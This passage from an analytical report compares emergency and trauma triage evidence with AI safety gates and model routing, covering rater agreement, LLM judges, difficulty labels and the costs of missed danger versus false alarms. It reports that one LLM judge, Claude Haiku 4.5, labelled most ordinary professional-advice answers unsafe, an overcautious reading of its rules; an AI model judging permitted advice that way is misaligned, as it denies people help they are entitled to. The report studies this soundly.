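The paper describes the admission and death figures as rates within the not-urgent group, but it's hard to believe that one in eight "not urgent" patients died. The figures are more likely shares of all admissions and deaths recorded under each scale, as in the paper's other tables. If so, the ESI still performed best. Its not-urgent group held 12.9% of patients but only 0.8% of deaths, about a sixteenth of what its size would suggest. That fraction was about a fifth for the Manchester system and a third for the Netherlands Standard.

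This is probably the best clinical evidence in favour of combining. A nurse who expects someone with a vague complaint to need blood tests and a scan may already suspect something serious, so asking about resources could reveal a worry that the questions about danger missed. The drawback appears in the last row of the table. The ESI kept its lowest levels so safe partly by moving more than two-thirds of patients into the middle.

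But all the ESI data came from one general hospital with two departments. Van Wegen and colleagues adjusted for age, complaint and type of hospital in their main analysis, but they couldn't separate the scale's effect from the effects of that hospital's patients, training and admission habits. The benefit also may not carry over to AI, because patients who need many tests are often seriously ill, while requests that need a powerful model are usually difficult without being dangerous.

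A triage scale that measures only urgency can stay about as accurate for years. In *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System*, Gräff, Berger and colleagues (2026) followed 355,135 patients at a hospital in Bonn from 2014 to 2023. They measured how well the triage levels separated patients who went to intensive care from those who didn't, with 0.5 being guesswork and 1 being perfect. The result stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 throughout, despite the pandemic, staff turnover and an ageing population. Wandl and colleagues give a similar figure of 0.88 for the ESI, but they calculated it across many studies, not within one hospital.

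### England's ambulance services

Ambulance services face a choice closer to the one a gate-first AI service faces. A call-taker must find out whether the caller's life is in danger, and a dispatcher must decide which vehicle and crew to send, if any. Until 2015, English services had at most 60 seconds to assess most emergency calls before the clock started on their response-time target. To meet the target, dispatchers often sent several vehicles before anyone knew what was wrong, then cancelled the ones they didn't need.

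The Ambulance Response Programme gave them more time, up to three minutes at first and then four or five in one service. The risk was that someone in cardiac arrest would wait while the call-taker worked through routine questions, so the programme put a short danger check at the front. Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Ambulance Response Programme*, evaluated the change for NHS England. In services that used NHS Pathways, one of the two question systems in English ambulance control rooms, a call then went roughly like this:

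1. The call-taker asks whether the patient is breathing, whether they are awake, and whether their breathing is noisy. If the patient isn't breathing, or is unconscious with noisy breathing, the service sends help at once.
2. The call-taker asks what the main problem is and checks the answer against a list of serious conditions and events. This step is called Nature of Call.
3. For everyone else, the call-taker continues through the NHS Pathways questions until they lead to a final code.
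4. The dispatcher chooses a vehicle and crew when the code arrives or the time runs out.

In England, the same three questions also come before the script of the other system, the Medical Priority Dispatch System. That script includes its own questions about consciousness and breathing near the start, and two negative answers produce a cardiac arrest code, as *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* describes.

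Early questions caught about 75% of cardiac arrests and other calls in the most urgent category, Red 1, before the main triage began. The rest had to wait for the longer main script, which gave the service a second chance to catch them. Missing about a quarter of these calls would be a poor result for a safety gate with no later check. The early questions also saved time. At South Western Ambulance Service, only 20% of Red 1 calls had reached a final code after one minute, and 86% after three. If dispatchers had waited for the code every time, some people who weren't breathing would have waited more than three minutes before anyone set off.

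One weakness is that call-takers may not return to the questions about breathing and wakefulness after the opening sequence, according to *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls*. A caller who wrongly says "yes, he's breathing" could therefore lead the call-taker to mishandle the rest of the call. *‘Every day was a learning curve’*, a study of UK ambulance staff, reports that a paramedic, nurse or doctor in the control room may review calls that are waiting as low priority, which is a partial safeguard.

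### Results of the ambulance trial

Turner and colleagues compared four services that adopted the new process in October 2015 with four that had not yet adopted it. They used weekly data from October 2014 to April 2016 and adjusted for season, call volume, and the hours ambulances lost queuing outside hospitals. Red 2 calls are also emergencies and made up 40 to 45% of the total, while Green 2 calls are less urgent but still need a vehicle.

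| Change relative to the comparison services | Red 1 | Red 2 | Green 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from call to assigning a vehicle | +12 seconds | +60 seconds | +288 seconds |
| Median time from call to arrival | No change | No change | +149 seconds |
| Service's own vehicles assigned, per 100 incidents | −10 | −6 | −12 |

Dispatchers took longer to assign a vehicle, but the typical emergency patient waited no longer for help because more vehicles were free. Turner and colleagues estimated that the change could free about 10,200 vehicle assignments a week across England. An assignment may last only minutes, so this isn't the same as 10,200 extra ambulances.

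The share of Red 2 calls that met the eight-minute target rose by 6.6 percentage points. This figure is less convincing, because the new rules also let the clock start later. The evaluators argue that the services gained no advantage from this, since they also waited longer before sending anyone. But the median time from the call itself, which is what matters to the patient, did not change. The slowest responses give better evidence of a benefit, since the time from the call within which 95% of Red 2 patients had help fell by almost three minutes.

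Services reported no serious incidents linked to the change, which is reassuring but depends on staff noticing and reporting when a delay caused harm. The trial also wasn't randomised, and demand was rising everywhere. The main comparison left out London, which was making other changes at the same time, and South Western, which changed its time limit four times. The early questions were introduced together with the longer assessment and the later clock start, so the trial can't show what the questions achieved alone. It shows only that a service could take longer to choose a vehicle without making its most urgent patients wait longer.

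In the second phase, three services tried new call categories, some of which were meant to separate patients who needed treatment on the spot from those who also needed transport to hospital. Ambulances took many patients from both kinds of category to hospital. Turner and colleagues suspected that the question systems could not predict who would need transport, much as ESI nurses struggle to predict resources, and suggested that the distinction might not be worth keeping. Calls also clustered in the middle, with 42 to 56% in the second of the new categories. This phase had no comparison group, but its results suggest that a few questions can identify many people in immediate danger long before anyone can say what resources they will need.

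A telephone service can also catch nearly all its dangerous cases without distinguishing them well from the others. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* looked at about 12,650 people with suspected COVID-19. Call-takers sent an ambulance to 95% of those who later died or needed organ support, but also to 83% of those who did neither. The 95% is far above the ESI's 65.9% mostly because call-takers had a very low threshold for sending help.

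### Would two numbers catch more?

A nurse who gives a stroke patient level 4 has already answered "no" to both of the ESI's opening questions about danger, so a separate danger score based on the same questions would also have missed the stroke. The low sensitivity in the Californian study is therefore weak evidence against putting danger and resources on one scale. It shows that danger is hard to judge in a few minutes, which would be true under any of the three designs.

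The shared scale probably does more harm after the nurse has missed the danger. Below level 2, a patient's place in the queue depends largely on how many tests the nurse expects them to need. A stroke patient expected to need only a brain scan ranks below someone with stomach pain who will need a scan and blood tests. On a scale that measured only urgency, even a mild suspicion could have moved the stroke patient ahead.

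Comparing the ESI with the Manchester system can't settle whether this happens often, because the two also differ in their questions, their training and the hospitals that use them. The ambulance trial can't settle it either, because it compared a hurried decision with a slower one that began with a danger check, and neither group used a combined scale. A better test would be fairly easy to run. Nurses could record their danger rating and their resource forecast separately, and a computer could work out the ordinary ESI level from the same answers. Researchers could then see which patients each method would have put first, and how many of California's 1.5 million overtriaged visits came from nurses overestimating the danger.

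## Whether raters agree on a combined label

A classifier learns to spot harmful requests from thousands of labelled examples, so it picks up the habits of whoever labelled them. Suppose two annotators split a set of questions about growing mould at home evenly, and one labels every question harmful while the other labels every question safe. The classifier is trained on near-identical questions with opposite labels, so its best estimate that the next one is harmful is about 50%, and more examples labelled this way would only confirm that estimate. If the stricter annotator also labels most of the chemistry questions, the classifier learns to be strict about chemistry.

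A combined label gives annotators a second thing to disagree about. Suppose two annotators agree on whether a request is harmful 95% of the time and on which model should handle it 80% of the time. If the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated, their combined labels will match for only 76% of requests. A developer who sees only the 76% can't tell whether the annotators need clearer rules about harm or about choosing a model.

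### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases to which two raters give the same label. It looks high whenever one label is rare. Suppose two raters each read the same 1,000 requests and each call 10 of them harmful, but they agree on only 5:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: harmless | 5 | 985 | 990 |
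| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

They agree on 990 requests, or 99%. But two people who each flagged 1% of requests at random would agree almost as often, because 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802, or 98.02%. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Here κ = (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49, so the raters' agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect.

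If a classifier trained on rater A's labels copied A perfectly, it would be 99% accurate when tested on rater B's labels but would catch only half of what B considers harmful.

Kappa is imperfect too, because a few cases can change it a lot when one label is rare. If the raters had agreed on 8 harmful requests instead of 5, kappa would have been 0.80. It makes sense to publish the counts as well.

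Raw agreement can be higher in one group of patients than another while kappa is lower. *Be careful with triage in emergency departments* compared nurses' and physicians' judgments of whether each of 1,578 patients in 17 French emergency departments was urgent. They agreed on 80% of patients aged 75 or over and 75% of younger ones, yet kappa was 0.29 for the older group and 0.44 for the younger. The published figures imply that about five in six of the older patients fell into one category, presumably "urgent", so chance alone would produce agreement on about 72% of them. Neither profession had to count resources, so trained clinicians can disagree even when they judge only urgency.

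### Disagreement at the dangerous end

On a five-level scale, some disagreements are bigger than others. Researchers often use weighted kappa, which makes large gaps count for more. In the most common version, each disagreement costs d², where d is the number of levels between the two ratings:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed cost) ÷ (average cost expected by chance)

If every disagreement cost 1 whatever its size, this formula would give ordinary kappa.

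In an invented example, two nurses triage the same 1,000 patients:

| | B: level 1 | B: level 2 | B: level 3 | B: level 4 | B: level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: level 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: level 2 | 10 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: level 3 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| A: level 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| A: level 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Each nurse put ten patients at level 1, but they didn't agree on any of them, so kappa for "level 1 or not?" is −0.01. Across all levels, ordinary kappa is still 0.97 and weighted kappa 0.98, which reviewers would call excellent agreement.

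Weighted kappa also gives every one-level error the same penalty, which is a poor fit for the ESI. A slip from level 2 to level 3 moves a high-risk patient into the longest queue, while a slip from 4 to 5 means a nurse expected one resource too few. Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?* that weighted kappa overstates reliability, because an error of one level can endanger a critically ill patient.

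Real studies show milder versions of this. Alquraini, Awad and Hijazi (2015), in *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, gave ten nurses in Riyadh 160 written cases based on real visits. Weighted kappa between senior and junior nurses was 0.77, which they class as good, and unweighted kappa was 0.63. Agreement was lowest on level 1, for patients who need resuscitation, at 52%, compared with 54 to 61% on the other four levels.

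The hospital's layout may explain part of this. Staff send patients at levels 1 and 2 to the same critical-care area and see them almost immediately, so nurses have little reason to distinguish carefully between them. Alquraini and colleagues also note that earlier studies found the highest agreement at the extremes of the scale, so low agreement at the most urgent levels is not a general rule.

A five-site study of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) in children found an overall agreement of 0.77, but *Aspects of triage for infants* notes that nurses' decisions varied for both the most critical and the mildest cases. *Pediatric emergency triage systems*, describing the same study, reports more inconsistency among the more acute patients.

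### Agreement on four triage scales

The most direct comparison between scales also concerns children. Ebrahimi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, with about 29,000 ratings or cases in total, and calculated a weighted kappa for each scale.

| Scale | Pooled weighted kappa (95% confidence interval) | Studies of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index | 0.81 (0.71–0.88) | Five, three of which reported unweighted kappa |
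| Manchester | 0.76 (0.52–0.88) | One, in the Netherlands, with two groups |
| Canadian | 0.57 (0.37–0.72) | Three, all in Canada |
| Australasian | 0.25 (0.20–0.30) | Three, all in Australia |

Pooled across all the scales, weighted kappa was 0.74 and unweighted kappa was 0.69. The choice of statistic affects measured agreement, but not enough to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

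Some of these studies asked nurses to rate real patients, and others used written cases. In the children's studies the two methods gave similar weighted kappas, 0.71 for real patients and 0.74 for written cases. Written cases might raise agreement because both raters read the same words, whereas a real patient can get worse or tell the second nurse something new. But written cases also leave out clues such as the patient's colour and breathing. Labelling AI requests is more like rating written cases, because the text of a request is usually all the rater has.

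Wider evidence on the Manchester system is consistent with the figure for children. *The reliability of the Manchester Triage System (MTS)* (2017) pooled seven studies and found a coefficient of 0.75. That figure doesn't separate weighted from unweighted kappas, or real patients from written cases.

Raters agree more on the Australasian scale outside the children's studies, but results vary a lot. Mirhaghi and Ebrahimi (2017), in *The Australasian Triage Scale Level 5 Criteria may need to be revised*, quote a pooled figure of 0.39 and point out that a patient with a clear airway, normal consciousness, and no trouble with breathing or circulation can qualify for either level 4 or level 5. This is consistent with a study described in *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, in which 31 nurses rating ten written cases agreed 60% of the time at level 1, 79% at level 3 and only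 39% at level 5. With ten cases spread over five levels, one confusing case could account for much of the difference.

Yet *Comparison of Reliability and Validity of the Chinese Four-Level and Three-District Triage* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found a weighted kappa of 0.73 for the Australasian scale when twelve nurses triaged 254 real patients at a Chinese hospital. Agreement on the Canadian scale varies just as much. Its weighted kappa was 0.77 in Riyadh, while a computerised version tested on 569 real patients in Canada had an unweighted kappa of 0.40. Training, patients and study design seem to affect agreement at least as much as the scale does.

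### Does counting resources help nurses agree?

The ESI, the only one of the four scales that counts resources, has the highest agreement in the table. There is no sign here that combining danger and resources makes nurses less consistent, and it may even help. "Will this child need a blood test and an X-ray?" is a more concrete question than "How urgent is this?", and nurses who work in the same department will have seen its doctors order the same tests many times. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the ESI's result to its simple structure and objective criteria.

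However, the ranking supports only weak conclusions. The Manchester system, which leaves resources out, is a close second, and its confidence interval overlaps almost entirely with the ESI's. Both scales use a fixed series of explicit questions, which could matter more than what the questions are about. The ESI's lead also depends heavily on two newer studies, which raised its unweighted figure from 0.67 to 0.79.

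The comparison is also unfair because nurses using the two scales judge different things. In the Californian data on adults, about 82% of patients were at ESI levels 3 to 5, where the level depends mostly on expected resources. An overall kappa for the ESI therefore reflects agreement about which tests patients will need much more than agreement about which patients are emergencies. The Manchester figure measures agreement about urgency at every level, so the ESI could easily have a higher kappa even if nurses using it agreed less about which patients were in danger.

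A fair test would have the same nurses apply both kinds of scale to the same patients. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* did this with only two nurses and 20 patients. Kappa was 0.61 for the ESI and 0.69 for a scale designed for heart and lung problems. With so few patients, a single changed rating could account for most of the difference.

Raters can also agree and be wrong, as when two nurses both place a stroke patient at level 4. The Manchester review found an agreement coefficient of 0.75 alongside a mistriage rate above 50%. Agreement on the ESI is high too, but Sax and colleagues found a one-third error rate in adults.

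Researchers who test AI on triage often treat the nurse's level as the right answer anyway. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the nurse's ESI level in 41.8% of 1,000 cases when it had only the patient's age, sex, complaint, pain score and vital signs. It matched in 71.1% when it also had a conversation between the nurse and patient.

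But GPT-4.1 wrote those conversations from the same records, and its instructions included the nurse's level and a description of how patients at that level behave. A check of 50 conversations found no new clinical information, only facts from the record, some reworded. The jump most likely happened because the conversations revealed the nurse's level. GPT-5.2 got better at reproducing the nurse's decisions, but that doesn't show it got better at recognising danger.

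### Six models judge the same requests

AI developers increasingly use language models as annotators because people are slow and expensive. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six such models would agree. The test used two groups of requests: 300 that asked for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions, such as whether to give someone a credit card, and 56 about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects.

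First, each judge classified the intent behind each request as safe, dual-use or malicious.

| Judge | Advice and decisions: safe | Advice and decisions: dual-use | Violence and crime: safe | Violence and crime: dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 59% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 25% | 7% | 18% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 68% | 29% | 0% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 14% | 2% | 20% |
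| Command A | 75% | 24% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 16% | 7% | 35% |

The study gives no kappa for intent, but its percentages limit how high it could be. Llama labeled 81% of the advice requests safe and Gemma only 13%, so they disagreed on at least 68% of them. Even if Llama labeled safe every request that Gemma did, their kappa for "safe or not" could be no higher than about 0.07. A safety gate trained on Llama's labels would therefore behave very differently from one trained on Gemma's.

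The judges then assessed GPT-4o Mini's answers to the same requests. For this, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but can handle more than two raters. These are the results in English:

| What the judges assessed | Advice and decisions: raw agreement | Advice and decisions: alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
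| Is the answer safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |

For advice, the judges agreed about safety slightly less often than chance would predict. Their raw agreement about refusals is misleading, as in the worked example. It was higher for advice than for violence, but only because GPT-4o Mini almost never refused to give advice. The alpha of 0.40 therefore depends on a handful of answers.

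Much of the disagreement about safety came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which labeled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it. Haiku agreed with the other judges only 45% of the time on average. The instructions to all six judges listed advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance could do damage, as an example of unsafe content, so Haiku seems to have applied the rule more literally than the others did. If the developer had settled each case by majority vote, the other five would have outvoted Haiku.

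The judges weren't always consistent with themselves either. Gemini rated a one-line estimate of a woman's credit score safe in English, but rated the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked an explanation or disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the verdict on the Hindi version. Across rewordings of the same answers, Gemini's safety verdicts matched 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34.

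All six judges are older or smaller than the best models available in late 2026, and those models may do better. The study had no full set of human labels, so it can't show which judge was right or whether people would have agreed more. Newer judges don't remove the need for people, at least with detailed categories, because the three language models that labelled RouteGuard's data agreed on only 62% of conversations.

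Judges can agree fairly well on openly harmful material such as violence, so a combined label might work there. They agree least on ordinary-looking requests for professional advice, which are also the ones it is most important for a task router to sort by difficulty.

### Difficulty labels change with the models

Difficulty labels can avoid disagreement between raters, because a developer can measure difficulty instead of asking for opinions. In *SCX Router*, Stepanov, Smechov and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that predicts a request's difficulty, its type and the models that suit it. To label difficulty, they ran a set of candidate models on the same tasks. The fewer models that solved a task, the higher they rated its difficulty on a five-level scale. If a program can check the answers, two people who follow this procedure with the same models should get nearly the same labels.

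But the label describes the models as well as the task. Stepanov and colleagues call it "roster-relative" and say that a different set of models, or a different rule for success, can change it. Suppose a service divides its scale into five equal bands by the share of models that succeed. Three of its eight models, or 37.5%, can solve a tax problem, which puts it in the second-hardest band. If the service adds a ninth model that can also solve it, four of nine succeed, or 44%, and the same problem moves to the middle band.

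Missing tests can distort the label too. In a larger collection, Stepanov and colleagues tested eleven models on different numbers of tasks and did not count a missing test as a failure. Otherwise, a task could have looked difficult just because few models had attempted it.

Their labels for task type don't depend on the models. Language models assigned these labels from the request itself, so unclear categories were again a problem. The classifier was almost perfect on translation and code, but for "problem solving" it scored only 0.13 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and wrong guesses. Stepanov and colleagues found the most confusion where categories overlapped in meaning, much as nurses struggle with the bottom two levels of the Australasian scale. They responded by defining the categories more clearly. For example, reasoning now means drawing conclusions, while problem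 solving means proposing a remedy and checking it.

Raters disagree about harm labels, and difficulty labels go out of date when the models change. A combined label has both problems. Suppose an assistant sends requests labelled "strong" to its best model, and someone asks it to delete a customer's records. Annotators chose "strong" partly because the small model often got such tasks wrong and partly because a mistake would be serious. A year later, a new small model handles these tasks well, so an automatic update changes the label to "weak". Deleting the wrong records would still do as much damage as before, but the label no longer reflects that.

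The right response to a harmful request can also depend on the model, as it does with Anthropic's biology safeguards, so a company that adds a model may need a new threshold for harm. The company can choose that threshold based on how much risk it will accept from the model, without asking annotators to relabel old requests.

Like the vLLM Semantic Router, SCX Router applies safety rules before balancing quality against cost. A developer who prefers a single label could still keep it up to date by storing the harm rating and difficulty results separately and recalculating the label whenever the models change. Annotators would then rate harm separately, even if the classifier had only one output.

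## What missed danger and false alarms cost

Most triage errors seem to cost patients only minutes. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, returned to the 5.3 million adult visits to Californian emergency departments and measured what happened after a nurse chose the wrong level. They adjusted for differences between patients and found two kinds of delay:

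- Seriously ill patients whom nurses had undertriaged waited 8 minutes longer for care than seriously ill patients with the right level.
- Patients with minor problems whom nurses had overtriaged waited 3 minutes longer for care than those with the right level, and stayed in the department 42 minutes longer.

A more urgent level can lengthen a visit, probably because a patient with a sprained wrist who gets level 3 joins the crowded middle of the queue instead of going to the team that treats minor cases. Overtriaged children with minor problems also stayed 36 minutes longer, according to *Current emergency room methods often overtriage children*, a summary from Kaiser Permanente, which runs these departments.

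If all of the roughly 1.5 million overtriaged visits lasted 42 minutes longer, they would add over a million hours in total, or about one extra patient in each of the 21 departments at all times for five years. The triage level may not cause all of that extra time, since nurses probably overtriage people who look worse, and doctors may keep those people longer anyway.

Kaiser Permanente also reports that the adult study found no increased risk of death from undertriage or the delays that followed it. The study also measured admission to intensive care, but that outcome is harder to interpret because the team's rules use early intensive care as one criterion for classifying a patient as seriously ill.

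### How a small average can hide a long delay

The finding on deaths is good news, but it doesn't show that every miss is harmless. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 undertriaged patients wait 2 extra minutes and the other ten wait 10 extra hours. The average extra wait is about 8 minutes, and the median is 2.

A study of three dangerous conditions gives a better idea of who those ten might be. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,929 patients from the same departments who had a major heart attack, bleeding around the brain, or an aortic dissection (a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery). The table gives adjusted times from arrival, in minutes.

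| Condition and step | Undertriaged | Correctly triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection: doctor orders chest scan | 46 | 37 |
| Aortic dissection: doctor orders a beta blocker | 48 | 31 |
| Aortic dissection: patient leaves for definitive care | 359 | 295 |
| Brain bleed: doctor orders head scan | 15 | 13 |
| Brain bleed: doctor orders blood-pressure drug | 118 | 85 |
| Brain bleed: patient leaves for definitive care | 150 | 143 |

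The last difference could easily be due to chance, and doctors disagree about how much early blood-pressure treatment helps after a brain bleed. The 64-minute delay for aortic dissection is more worrying. When the aorta tears close to the heart, the risk of death is roughly 0.5% to 2% for each hour after symptoms begin.

Nurses had placed 146 of the 480 dissection patients at level 3. If all 146 had waited the extra 64 minutes at that risk, the delay would have killed between one and three people in five years. This is a rough estimate, because not every dissection is close to the heart, but it shows why a study of 5.3 million visits could find no increase in deaths even if some misses were fatal. The study of the three conditions could include only patients with a diagnosis, so it left out anyone who died in the department before a doctor worked out what was wrong.

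For heart attacks, by contrast, undertriage made less than a minute's difference to how soon a doctor or nurse ordered an electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart tracing that reveals this kind of attack. Nurses placed 16% of these patients at level 3, but the typical order came within 5 minutes of arrival whatever the triage level. All 21 departments have a protocol that lets triage nurses start an ECG quickly, and Sax and colleagues think this protocol mattered more than the level did.

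That is decent evidence for a second check that doesn't depend on the first one's result. A second check works for heart attacks because an ECG is quick, cheap and fairly specific. No such test exists for aortic dissection, and more than half of those patients didn't report chest pain. Treating everyone who might have a dissection as urgent would overwhelm the department.

### Tolerated error rates in trauma care

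Trauma care has explicit limits for both missed danger (undertriage) and false alarms (overtriage). The American College of Surgeons, which sets standards for American trauma centres, has traditionally aimed for undertriage below 5% and accepted much more overtriage. *Mortality of trauma patients treated at trauma centers compared to non-trauma centers*, a Swedish study, puts the overtriage limit at 25–35%. Iowa's health department also calls for undertriage below 5% in its state trauma criteria (Iowa HHS, 2021).

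Undertriage here means taking a severely injured patient to a hospital that lacks the right level of care. "Severely injured" usually means a score above 15 on the Injury Severity Score, which combines the severity of a patient's worst injuries into one number.

The two limits are shares of different groups, so dividing 35% by 5% doesn't show that a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 injured people are severely hurt. With 5% undertriage, ambulance crews take 95 of them to a trauma centre and miss 5. If 35% of the patients who reach the trauma centre don't need it, about 51 are false alarms. The standard would therefore allow around ten false alarms for each miss. If severe injuries were rarer, the same percentages would allow the same ratio, but crews would have to be much better at ruling out minor injuries to achieve it.

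Few trauma systems meet these limits. According to the Swedish study, estimates of undertriage in the United States and Europe range from about 20% to 60%. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that hospitals in Norway failed to send a trauma team to meet 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24%) in 2023. Overtriage can also far exceed its limit. At four Danish trauma centres, 81% to 95% of children met by a trauma team did not have severe injuries, according to *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark*.

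Training may help. *Right patient to the right place* describes a six-year programme in which a trauma centre taught ambulance crews, gave them advice by telephone and told them how their patients had fared. Undertriage fell from 32.7% to 6.3%, but there was no comparison group, so it's hard to know how much of the fall came from the programme.

A rate can also look low because of its denominator. In the Paris region, researchers traced 43 road-traffic victims who died in hospitals without specialised trauma care. *Direct transport vs secondary transfer to level I trauma centers* gives the rate of undertriage leading to death as 0.15%, apparently of all recorded victims, but the same 43 people made up 4.5% of the deaths.

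### Do missed trauma patients die more often?

Simple comparisons of death rates contradict each other. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents*, a German study, cites earlier research in which 30% of undertriaged patients died, compared with 21% of those who correctly received a full trauma team. But none of the few undertriaged patients in the study itself died.

*Is level 1 trauma care necessary for all severely injured older patients?* covers 10,899 severely injured patients aged 70 and over in the Netherlands. The odds of death were 41% lower outside major trauma centres. This doesn't mean that trauma centres are dangerous, because their patients had worse injuries on average and more severe head injuries. Ambulance crews had apparently sorted many of them correctly.

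Age can distort the comparison the other way. In Norway, 38 of the 254 undertriaged patients died, but 36 of them were over 64, and 37 had been hurt in low-energy falls. A frail 85-year-old who falls at home may look less badly injured than a young motorcyclist and also be less likely to survive the same injury. Some of these patients might have died even with a trauma team waiting.

Two studies tried to correct for such differences. *Effect of under triage on early mortality after major pediatric trauma* followed 1,143 injured children in the French Alps, of whom 547 needed specialised care. About a third of those went to a hospital that couldn't provide it. This undertriage raised their risk of dying within 24 hours by 3.1 or 6.0 percentage points, depending on the method of adjustment. For roughly 180 undertriaged children, that would be about 6 or 11 extra deaths. Only 19 children in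 the study died within 24 hours, so a few cases could change the estimate a lot.

*The influence of inter-hospital transfers on mortality in severely injured patients* studied 1,065 severely injured Dutch patients whom ambulances first took to a lower-level centre. Doctors then transferred 322 of them to a higher-level one. After adjustment, the transferred patients were 74% less likely to die within 24 hours and 35% less likely to die within 30 days than those who stayed.

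The 24-hour figure probably overstates the benefit of transfer. Someone who dies half an hour after arriving can't be transferred, so the transferred group excludes many of the earliest deaths. That would also explain why the apparent benefit is smaller at 30 days.

Undertriage probably kills some trauma patients, but nobody knows how many. This needn't conflict with the Californian result on deaths, because an undertriaged patient in an emergency department is misplaced in the queue but already at the right hospital. An undertriaged trauma patient may be at a hospital that cannot perform the operation they need.

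### Can false alarms kill?

In ordinary trauma care, overtriage mostly wastes money and staff time. After a bombing, it might be fatal, because dozens of lightly injured people can occupy the surgeons and beds that a few dying patients need.

*Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut* (Frykberg and Tepas, 1988) reviewed 220 bombings and found that, in the major ones, deaths among critically injured survivors rose with overtriage, the share of people selected for immediate care who were not critically injured. *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (Frykberg, 2002) repeated the analysis with ten bombings or groups of bombings.

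| Bombing | Overtriage | Deaths among critically injured survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Guildford pubs, 1974 | 8% | 0 of 22 |
| Craigavon, 1970s | 20% | 5 of 113 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 37% | 5 of 52 |
| Tower of London, 1974 | 47% | 1 of 10 |
| Buenos Aires, 1994 | 56% | 4 of 14 |
| Birmingham pubs, 1974 | 57% | 2 of 9 |
| Bologna, 1980 | 73.5% | 11 of 48 |
| Cu Chi, Vietnam, 1969 | 75% | 1 of 3 |
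| Old Bailey, London, 1973 | 79% | 1 of 4 |
| Beirut, 1983 | 80% | 7 of 19 |

The correlation between overtriage and the death rate is 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. (The counts published for Buenos Aires imply 77% overtriage rather than 56%, and the higher figure would fit the line better.) Frykberg concluded that overtriage can lead to the deaths of patients whom doctors could have saved.

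The death rate for a single bombing can rest on very small numbers, and the Old Bailey's 25% reflects one death. The pattern still holds when the bombings are pooled. In the four with overtriage below 50%, 11 of 197 critically injured survivors died (6%), compared with 26 of 97 (27%) in the other six.

Confounding by distance from hospitals is harder to dismiss. Beirut and Cu Chi were far from large hospitals. Rescuers had to evacuate nearly everyone, which raised overtriage, and treatment came late, which raised deaths. In Beirut, six of the seven patients who later died had waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment. However, leaving out both places only lowers the correlation to 0.90, so remoteness can't be the whole explanation.

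The definition of "critically injured" might explain more. If one hospital uses a looser definition than another, more of the people it treats first will count as critical, so its overtriage rate will be lower. A smaller share of its critical patients will also die, because some weren't very badly hurt. Overtriage and death rates would then rise and fall together even if false alarms did no harm. At Guildford and Craigavon, about a third of survivors counted as critically injured, compared with 2.5% at the Old Bailey, though the bombs may account for some of that difference.

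Simulations also give less support to the idea that overtriage itself is the problem. Frykberg describes one in which cutting overtriage from 50% to 25% did not improve patient outcomes. *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007) modelled triage, treatment bays, operating rooms and critical patients' rising risk of death as they waited. More overtriage sometimes raised deaths and sometimes lowered them. More cautious staff, for example, send more lightly injured people for immediate care but also miss fewer critical ones. In every scenario, the number of critical patients per available treatment unit mattered more than the overtriage rate.

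In the London bombings of 7 July 2005, rescuers gave priority to 55 patients, of whom at most 20 were critically injured, so overtriage was at least 64%. At that rate, a straight line through Frykberg's ten bombings predicts that about 24% of the critically injured, or five of the 20, would die. Three died. The difference is only two people, so London doesn't refute the correlation between overtriage and deaths, but it shows that high overtriage need not lead to a very high death rate. The Royal London Hospital's resuscitation room was full within 15 minutes, but hospitals in that position can still make space by repeating triage and moving patients on quickly.

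Taken together, the evidence suggests that false alarms are most dangerous when they compete with real emergencies for something scarce.

### One hundred thousand requests

Suppose an AI service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its safety gate flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
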